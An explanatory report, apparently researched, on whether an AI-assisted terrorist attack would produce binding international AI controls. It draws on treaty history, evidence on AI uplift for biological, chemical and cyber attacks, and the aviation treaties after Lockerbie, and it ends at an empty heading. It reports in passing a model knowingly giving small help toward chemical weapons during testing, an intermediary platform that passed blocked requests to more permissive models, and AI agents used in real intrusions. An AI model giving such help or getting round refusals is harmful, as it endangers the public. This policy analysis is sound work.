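# Would an AI-Assisted Terrorist Attack Lead to Binding International Controls on AI?

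## What does it mean for a terrorist attack to trigger binding controls on AI?

So far, artificial intelligence (AI) is governed mostly by national laws and the policies of the companies that build it. Governments have discussed AI at summits and in the United Nations, but no treaty or UN decision limits the capability of the systems that states or companies may build. Many specialists expect that a disaster would change this. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, they reason that politicians find abstract risks credible only after something terrible has happened, and that the shock then removes political obstacles. A terrorist attack could be such a disaster.

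Suppose a dozen people acting for no government release a dangerous pathogen in a railway station in a large European city, killing four hundred people within a month. On a laptop, the police find months of conversation with an AI model, which answered questions that nobody in the group could answer alone. A company in another country built the model and put it online for anyone to download. The government of the attacked country would act within days, whatever other countries thought. It is much less clear whether other governments would then accept a rule binding all of them, and what that rule would forbid.

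As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public record of a biological, chemical or cyber attack in which a non-state actor (a person or group acting without state authority) killed many people with the help of AI. The known cases are of other kinds. Tech Against Terrorism, in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), counted more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", and linked them to more than 70 deaths. A British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport has reviewed a list of such cases. The examples in *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, include a car bombing in Las Vegas and a stabbing in Finland.

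An attack can be described as "linked" to AI even when the connection is slight. The list also includes the car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed 11 people. Indian investigators allege that one of the accused asked OpenAI's ChatGPT questions, but Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes research into rockets rather than the car bomb. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026) says the misuse contributed "directly" to the blast, which the Small Wars Journal account does not support.

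AI-assisted cyberattacks are far more common, and the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 since January 2023. Yet in November 2026 security experts were still warning of future deaths from such attacks, according to *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a Financial Times article.

### Five kinds of response

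After an attack like the one in the railway station, governments could respond in five broad ways. The list below runs from steps a government can take immediately on its own to steps that require it to give up some of its freedom.

1. Emergency powers at home: exceptional powers of policing, surveillance, detention or regulation. Sri Lanka and Russia, for instance, have restricted access to large online platforms over matters such as alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks, as GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, noted.
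2. Domestic input controls: rules on the materials, equipment or services that an attacker needs, such as a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA check what their customers order.
3. Informal coordination between states: shared warnings, joint declarations and common standards without legal force, such as the declaration on AI risks that governments issued at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.
4. A binding duty to legislate: an obligation on every state to pass and enforce laws against private actors, such as the Security Council laid down for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540 (2004).
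5. A binding capability limit with verification: a restriction on what states and their companies may themselves build, hold or release. The Chemical Weapons Convention is of this type, since its members must destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors.

A government can take several of these measures at once, and their order doesn't reflect how harsh they feel to the people subject to them. Detention without charge, for example, is harsher on the detainee than any treaty on computer chips. Domestic controls have already been applied to AI models, though not because of terrorism. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic came under temporary export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GNET knew of no public case in which a state had applied its counter-terrorism export rules to a model.

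Newspapers could fairly call either a duty to legislate or a capability limit "global AI controls", but the two place very different obligations on a government. Under a duty to legislate, the government promises to police the people and firms on its territory. In the railway-station case, the country where the AI company is based might have to make it a crime to supply certain AI services to terrorists, and require companies to check their customers. Its army could still use models of any strength, and its state laboratories could still build them. A capability limit binds the government itself, and might forbid anyone in the country, including the defence ministry, from building a model above an agreed size.

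Compliance also has to be checked differently in each case. Anyone can look up whether a state has passed a law, although it takes more work to find out whether the police enforce it. To learn what a rival state has built in a guarded data centre, inspectors need access that the rival has strong reasons to refuse.

Terrorists are an enemy that most governments share. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists. For the rivalry between great powers, it instead proposes a standoff in which each side holds back because the others could sabotage its projects. If that is right about governments' interests, an attack by a non-state group gives them a strong reason to restrain such groups but only a weak reason to restrain themselves.

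A rule that obliged every state to forbid the publication of strong AI models would look like a law against private misuse, but it belongs with the capability limits because it restricts what a state's own companies may release. It would take a product away from companies that have broken no law and from governments that want those companies to win customers abroad. Governments would probably resist it as they resist the other capability limits.

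### How a rule comes to bind a state

States bind themselves mostly through treaties. Governments first negotiate and adopt a text. A state then signs, which normally commits it to little more than not undermining the treaty's purpose. It usually consents to the obligations themselves by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications specified in its text, and even then it binds only the states that joined.

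How long this takes depends heavily on that last requirement. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to warn others of a radioactive release that could cross borders, needed the consent of only three states. It entered into force in October 1986, six months after the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Binding texts can also be weak in other ways. The Pandemic Agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, and The Option Space notes that the United States is not participating and that the agreement has no direct power of enforcement.

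The UN Security Council offers a shorter route to binding controls. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that a situation threatens international peace and then order measures in response. All states agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN, so none has to ratify them, though many will need new laws to comply. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council normally binds states when it "decides" that they shall do something, but not when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do it.

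The UN Security Council has so far only debated AI, and its debates are not binding. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that at a session in September 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told members that the UN should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme", while China's ambassador called for closer cooperation. The Council discussed new technologies again on 24 November, when India's ambassador called possible misuse by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that at the same debate the Secretary-General renewed his call for a binding instrument on weapons that choose their own targets, which would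 be a capability limit on armies. Press accounts of the two meetings mention no decision.

A non-binding commitment is a promise that a government can break without legal responsibility, though its reputation may suffer. Governments like them because they are quick to make and need no parliamentary approval, and some of these promises do change behaviour. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review the safety of nuclear plants. The teams came only at a government's invitation and could not enforce anything, but The Option Space credits work of this kind with strengthening the cooperation that states drew on after Chernobyl.

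### What an AI developer controls

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the numbers until the model gives good answers. Training takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips that few companies can make. Anyone with the finished weights can run the model using far less compute than training took.

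The developer decides what happens to the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can read customers' questions, refuse to answer, close an account or call the police. But it may misjudge a case. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a user who had been describing gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police, as Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) recounts, but the company's leaders saw no "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI only banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have since increased, either because it reports more readily or because it has more to report, and it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to HeadTopics.

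A developer can instead publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor its use. Tech Against Terrorism warns that free tools can remove the safety controls. Nobody can recall the copies. Someone who steals secret weights can use them in much the same way. The company in the railway-station case had therefore given up control of its model long before the attack. A government that wanted to act afterwards would have to track down copies, control the chips that run them, or make rules for the next model.

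Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals for countering terrorists rely on the same points of control. They want states to know where the most advanced chips are, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and give companies reasons to detect and block malicious use.

### Policy windows

Some disasters lead to new rules and others do not. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how subjects reach the US federal government's agenda. He described three largely separate streams. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a dramatic event. The second consists of proposals, which specialists may have been refining for years with little attention. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests.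 When the streams come together, a policy window opens briefly, and people with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to get it through before the window closes.

The Option Space applies this account to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers signed open letters, the EU amended its draft AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, but the resulting agreements between states were non-binding declarations.

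A terrorist attack would certainly supply the problem. Whether it also supplied favourable politics would depend on the proposal, since an angry public may want wider police powers but care little about a treaty. Kingdon was also describing a single government. A treaty needs a policy window in several capitals at once, and their governments may disagree about what the attack showed.

The Option Space draws on nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and COVID-19 to suggest that shocks are more likely to lead to international agreements when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main states' political interests align and a solution is ready. The railway-station case seems to fail most of these conditions. Unless the disease spreads, the harm from four hundred deaths in one city stays within one country, and experts would argue for years about how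 much the AI model had contributed. But the sample is small, was drawn partly from cases that people already cite in debates about AI, and includes no terrorist attacks. The Option Space calls its result "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

### Causing a rule and speeding one up

An event can get credit for a rule that governments were already working toward. Scientists first warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British researchers published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on the chemicals, followed in 1987. By then the UN had a forum for the talks and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. The discovery probably led to limits sooner and may have made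 them stricter, but the plan for them predated it.

Chernobyl comes closer to causing a rule. Within five months of the explosion, states adopted two binding conventions, on early notification and on assistance. The IAEA had already issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the accident led states to make existing advice binding. It did not lead to a capability limit, such as a limit on reactors. The size of a disaster is also not enough to produce binding rules. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale, but the states that met afterwards agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

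In a usefully strict sense, an attack triggers binding controls on AI if it leads states to adopt a duty to legislate or a capability limit that they would otherwise have refused or put off for many years. Judging whether this happened requires knowing what text existed the day before the attack and who opposed it. If a draft was already close to adoption, the attack changed only the date. If powerful states had rejected the draft and then accepted it, giving the attack as their reason, the attack had a much larger effect.

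If attacks mostly speed up existing plans, then the proposals governments have ready at the time matter more than the death toll. Interior ministries usually have proposals for wider surveillance, and export-control law already exists. But governments would have to decide who verifies a limit on AI models before they could adopt a verified one, since, as The Option Space observes, AI has no body with the technical expertise and diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986.

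## Could a terrorist group use AI to kill on a large scale today?

The railway-station attack assumed that an AI model could give a group knowledge it lacked. Whether today's models can do that depends on their uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available help, such as internet search. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who can find the textbook. The answer differs between biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, partly because researchers have tested models far more in some of these fields than in others. It also depends on the user, since advice that is useless to a beginner may save a trained microbiologist months of work.

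### Biology

Biological weapons worry specialists most, because a disease can spread beyond the people first infected. AI models already do well on written tests of relevant knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-risk non-profit SecureBio helped to develop, has 322 difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, including what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22%. When the test came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. Newer models have scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

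People without training gain less from the models than these scores suggest. In a study by the company Scale AI, novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, which is higher than the experts' score but only about half of what the newest models score alone. Some of the gap may be because the novices used older models. The rest is probably because novices have to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer. Even so, Scale AI found that novices with a model's help consistently beat novices who had only internet search, and outscored trained experts on several tests.

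All of these tests take place on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

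Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models did help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a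 moderate one. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, draws much the same conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Such knowledgeable models may have helped so little because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing and watching rather than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

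This makes the trial less reassuring about the future. If novices failed partly because the chatbot gave wrong answers, and not only because they lacked manual skill, each improvement in accuracy removes part of the obstacle. Four stronger models came out in the six months before the results appeared, and Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they seem less prone to the plausible but wrong genetic sequences that had misled his participants.

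Machines may also replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents (models that carry out a job in several steps using software tools), a model wrote control programs for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. The model corrected its first drafts after researchers showed it the error messages, and the robot succeeded in all three runs. This was one routine procedure in a well-equipped laboratory, and a group without a robot or a laboratory gains nothing from it. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models on specialist software that predicts or designs proteins. Many of the models picked the right tool for a stated function about 80% of the time. They did worse when the question came inside a realistic research scenario, and most could not operate the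 tools reliably. The models that companies keep on their own servers often refused to help when viruses were involved.

Much of what an attacker would need to do remains untested. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could have obtained them. No published experiment has shown whether AI helps anyone make a real pathogen or keep production going long enough for a weapon. Some of these questions may remain unanswered, because making parts of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Active Site planned a second trial for late 2026.

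A trial can also understate what determined users would achieve. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), noted that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment might be one of the best ways to get help. Outside developers may also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. The co-author still thinks, based on the result, that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from test scores, and several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

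A terrorist group might also recruit someone with a biology degree. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic also asked biology experts to plan a catastrophic biological agent with the help of Mythos, and one evaluator judged that some of the model's suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, sees a paradox in this, because a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. This is less of a problem for a user with enough training to catch the mistakes, who probably has the most to gain from the model's help.

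### Chemistry

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons, and most of it comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic uses two thresholds that both cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel weapons.

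*CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that the company thought Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a restricted group in April 2026, had "likely crossed" CB-1. Anthropic called the remaining risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, it judged that the later Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

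A finding that a model has probably crossed CB-1 is hard to reconcile with a trial in which novices gained almost nothing. Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview came out months after the trial ended. Another part is that the trial counted people who finished a laboratory task, while a company decides on safeguards based on what it can no longer rule out. A cautious company will therefore conclude that a model has crossed its threshold before anyone has shown that a novice can succeed. Such a finding is a reason for precaution, but it doesn't measure how many people could now make a weapon.

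The finding is even harder to interpret for chemical weapons. Anthropic's risk report covers known types of chemical and biological weapons in a single threat model, so it is hard to tell how much of the concern is chemical. The news site SOFX reported that in Anthropic's tests Claude Opus 4.6, when operating a computer, was sometimes found "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". This is evidence that the model's safety training could fail, but it doesn't show whether the help would have been useful to an attacker. There seems to be no published trial of AI assistance in a chemistry laboratory.

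There is some reason to expect AI to help attackers less with chemical weapons than with biological ones. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker must make and disperse enough of it to kill hundreds of people. Even with a model's advice, the attacker would still need materials, equipment and a place to work undisturbed.

### Cyberattacks

AI has most clearly changed what private groups can do in computer crime. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on one such network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished the exercise before. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded target.

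Criminals are already using weaker models on real companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operators whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and, from there, taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Another intrusion went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic says an activist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a Russian espionage group each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have required a team of specialists a year earlier.

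Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product, and it presents the cases as the most notable rather than typical. It also examined 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to organise many AI-driven steps into one operation, rather than technical skill, now separates dangerous users from the rest.

None of this has led to mass death, and investigators have rarely been able to link a particular death to a cyberattack of any kind. In 2020 a patient died after ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn an ambulance away, but German prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused the death. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death. Statistical work suggests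 that there have been more deaths than these cases show. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

Deaths of this sort come one at a time, in different hospitals, and often nobody notices that an attack caused them. An attack on electricity or water could be more sudden. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that hackers had attacked energy and water infrastructure, including in the United States, and that a destructive cyberattack had hit an energy generator in Britain (LBC, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). But operators can often switch to manual control or shut down safely, so a hacker who wants to kill many people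 has to defeat those safeguards as well as the computers. AI makes break-ins faster, but there is little public evidence on whether it helps defeat the safeguards.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

The best-known attacks in which investigators found chatbot use were bombings with conventional explosives. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven bystanders. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program.

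Investigators did not show that either bomber needed a chatbot, and instructions for improvised explosives were available long before AI. Both bombers killed only themselves. The 30 or so cases that Tech Against Terrorism counted averaged a little more than two deaths each.

The evidence that comes closest to a biological weapon involves researchers, not terrorists. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support the development of such weapons. One researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu and the genetic changes that might let it spread between mammals through the air. Anthropic said that such work can help scientists spot dangerous natural strains, but that the same knowledge could help someone create one. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted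 scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, all the people involved were working scientists, and the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". It still banned their accounts. A 30-day review found about 35 research efforts that raised concern, according to *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

Some of the activity may have served governments. One case, which Anthropic linked to a military research institute, was a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling" examples of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If he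 is right, the cases are better evidence of rivalry between states than of terrorism.

The chikungunya case also shows the risk of relying on one company's safeguards. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the applicant had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that passed rejected questions on to other companies' more permissive models. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, adds that the platform's operator regained access under new identities after Anthropic banned the accounts. A terrorist group could do the same or use an open-weight model.

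Security services have seen terrorists try to use AI, though not for biological weapons. McCallum said that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He described AI's effect on biological weapons as "not yet realised", but gave it more weight than any other form of misuse. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). McCallum gave no numbers or details of the plots, so outsiders can't judge how much AI contributed to them.

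### How likely is such an attack?

Sceptics point out that biological attacks are rare. Most terrorists use guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs, which are reliable and easy to get, and groups tend to copy methods that have worked for others. Few people strongly want to kill strangers, and few can make a biological weapon. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the two groups rarely overlap. According to the same article, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and the will to kill, tried and failed to make biological weapons.

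People who are more worried accept most of this history but doubt that the pattern will continue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks the world has been safe because the skill took years to learn and few people who learned it wanted to misuse it. If a model can supply the skill, the number of possible attackers grows from a few thousand specialists with steady careers to everyone with a grievance and an internet connection. The 10,000 new doctorates don't rebut this argument, because they are evidence only that trained biologists seldom become terrorists.

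Amodei's argument applies today only to the extent that models give the skill to people who lack it, and the laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 they mostly did not. He also has to show that an angry person who can buy a rifle would choose a pathogen, which is a harder way to kill. That objection is weaker for an organised group that wants to kill more people than guns can. McCallum said that many terrorists since al-Qaeda in the period of the 11 September attacks "would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have found them hard to get. Such groups already have the motive, so even modest help from AI could matter.

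How much AI could help a group release a weapon is also uncertain. Most evaluations test whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. AI agents already handle planning and logistics fairly well in other fields. Past attackers have failed at this stage too, so a test that covers only the laboratory could miss some of the help a group would get.

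In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it was 0.18% among those who had best predicted the result of the laboratory trial. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

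The question also differs from the one that matters for binding controls. It did not require terrorists or AI to be involved, so the figure is too high for an AI-assisted attack of that size. But the threshold of 100,000 deaths is far above the toll of any attack by a non-state group, and the four hundred deaths in the railway-station case would not have met it. Governments have changed their laws after attacks that killed a dozen people, so an attack large enough to alarm them is more likely than an outbreak of the size the forecasters considered. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for such an attack.

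## What rules followed attacks on aircraft and bombings with everyday chemicals?

Attacks on airliners have led to more treaties than any other kind of terrorism. The United Nations lists 19 international instruments against terrorism. Seven concern civil aviation, and an eighth, on plastic explosives, exists because an airliner was bombed. States negotiated these eight through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common rules for air transport. Most oblige governments to punish attackers. The treaty on plastic explosives is unusual because it restricts something attackers need.

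### Prosecute or extradite

The earliest of these treaties, the Tokyo Convention of 1963, had little to do with terrorism. It closed gaps in the law on offences aboard aircraft. Tswanya (1991), in *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives*, describes a case in which two passengers fought on an airliner over the high seas, and the crowd that gathered shifted the aircraft's weight and made it hard to balance. American courts could not punish the two men because no US law covered such an offence there. The convention confirmed that the state where an aircraft is registered may try offences on board, and it gave the commander powers to keep order. It did not make hijacking a crime and dealt only with its aftermath.

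Hijacking then became common, with around 80 attempts worldwide in 1969. In September 1970 Palestinian hijackers blew up three empty airliners on a desert airstrip in Jordan. Three months later states adopted the Hague Convention, which ICAO's lawyers had begun to draft before the Jordan hijackings. Its parties must make hijacking a serious crime. A party that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the hijacking took place. The Montreal Convention of 1971 applied the same duty to sabotage, including bombs on aircraft.

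The duty to prosecute or extradite was meant to stop hijackers from escaping trial by fleeing abroad. Before it, a suspect could flee to a state whose courts had no power over crimes committed elsewhere, or which saw him as a political refugee. In October 1970 two Soviet citizens hijacked an Aeroflot plane to Turkey and killed a stewardess. Turkey's supreme court ruled that their political motive did not protect them from extradition, according to Tswanya. The Turkish government still did not extradite them, and Turkish courts tried them instead. The Hague Convention accepts either extradition or prosecution, so governments that distrust each other's courts can both join.

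The treaties barely regulated the means of attack. They contained a general promise to try to prevent attacks, but no rules on who could buy explosives or how airports should check luggage. Hijackings in the United States fell sharply only in 1973, after a domestic rule required airlines to screen every passenger. An agreement with Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, probably helped too.

### From Lockerbie to a treaty

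On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a Czechoslovak plastic explosive, in a radio-cassette player.

Within six weeks, on 30 January 1989, ICAO's governing Council asked for a group of specialists on detecting explosives. On 16 February it urged states to consider an international system for marking explosives, which means adding a substance that detectors can find. The UN Security Council took up the idea in June. Its Resolution 635 (1989) "urges" ICAO to intensify this work and "calls upon" states to share their research. All fifteen members voted in favour without debate, in a meeting that lasted five minutes, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record* (1989).

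Two weeks later ICAO's Council made a treaty the legal committee's top priority. That autumn Czechoslovakia, where Semtex was made, joined the United Kingdom in proposing the ICAO resolution that ordered a draft treaty.

The first draft, by the British lawyer A. W. G. Kean, followed the model of the Hague and Montreal treaties. It defined an international crime, had clauses on prosecution and extradition, and exempted explosives held by armies and police. The British government offered a narrower text that had no criminal clauses and covered only the manufacture and movement of unmarked explosives, but it also applied to military stocks. The American draft went further, with clauses on consultation and reporting that Tswanya, an observer at the final conference, thought belonged to disarmament law. Another delegation asked for inspections. The airlines' association wanted the treaty to cover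 all industrially made explosives, and Brazil wanted markings that would identify the manufacturer.

Delegates based the treaty on the British text and left out most of these additions. Several delegations responded to the airlines' proposal by pointing out that Resolution 635 and two similar resolutions mentioned only plastic and sheet explosives. Resolution 635, which the Security Council had adopted in a five-minute meeting, created no obligation, but its wording helped to limit what the treaty could cover. States adopted the convention on 1 March 1991, a little over two years after the bombing.

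Earlier bombings had led to nothing comparable. At the conference, Cuba's delegate recalled that after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner in 1976, killing 73 people, ICAO had only passed a resolution of condemnation. The Air India bombing of June 1985 killed 329 people, more than died at Lockerbie. An Indian court of inquiry asked ICAO to review aviation security, but India's delegate said that nothing tangible had followed internationally until Lockerbie.

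The death toll therefore can't explain why Lockerbie led to a treaty. One likely reason is that Pan Am 103 fell on land, while the Air India wreckage lay on the floor of the Atlantic. Investigators at Lockerbie could establish that the explosive was Semtex, which gave governments a specific product to regulate. Another is that most of the Lockerbie victims were American, and the United States and the United Kingdom had far more influence at ICAO and in the Security Council than Cuba or India. No draft of a marking treaty seems to have existed before the bombing, so the case that Lockerbie caused a binding rule is stronger than the case for Chernobyl, where voluntary guidelines had come first.

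### What the convention requires

Dogs and machines that search for vapour have trouble finding plastic explosives because the main ingredients hardly evaporate at room temperature. Manufacturers therefore mix a little of a detection agent evenly into the explosive. This chemical evaporates more readily and gives off a vapour that detectors can recognise.

Under ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), each party must prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory and their movement across its borders. A technical annex lists the approved detection agents and the minimum concentration of each. Each minimum is now at most 1% of the explosive's mass. States can change the annex without a new treaty. A commission of 15 to 19 experts follows technical developments and recommends amendments, which take effect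 unless five or more parties object within 90 days. States used this procedure to remove one agent in 2002 and to raise the minimum for another tenfold in 2005.

Existing stocks were harder to deal with because armies held large quantities. Private owners had three years after the treaty took effect in their country to use up, destroy or mark their unmarked explosives, or make them permanently ineffective. Armies and police forces had fifteen years. Explosives already built into military devices such as shells and missiles were exempt. Many developing countries wanted each state to destroy its stocks on its own territory, because they feared that richer states would dump them abroad. Tswanya notes that no industrialised country supported them, and the conference did not include that requirement for the main stocks.

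The convention needed 35 ratifications, including at least five from states that declared themselves producers. It entered into force on 21 June 1998, more than seven years after its adoption and nine and a half years after the bombing. By April 2010 it had 143 parties, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010).

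The treaty has no inspectors. Parties tell ICAO what measures they have taken, and enforcement depends on national police. The treaty also does nothing about explosives already in the wrong hands, because nobody can add a detection agent to them. In 1990 the new Czechoslovak president, Václav Havel, said that his country's former communist government had sold 1,000 tonnes of Semtex to Libya. The drafters also accepted that the treaty would have no effect on secret laboratories.

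### Why this treaty was easy

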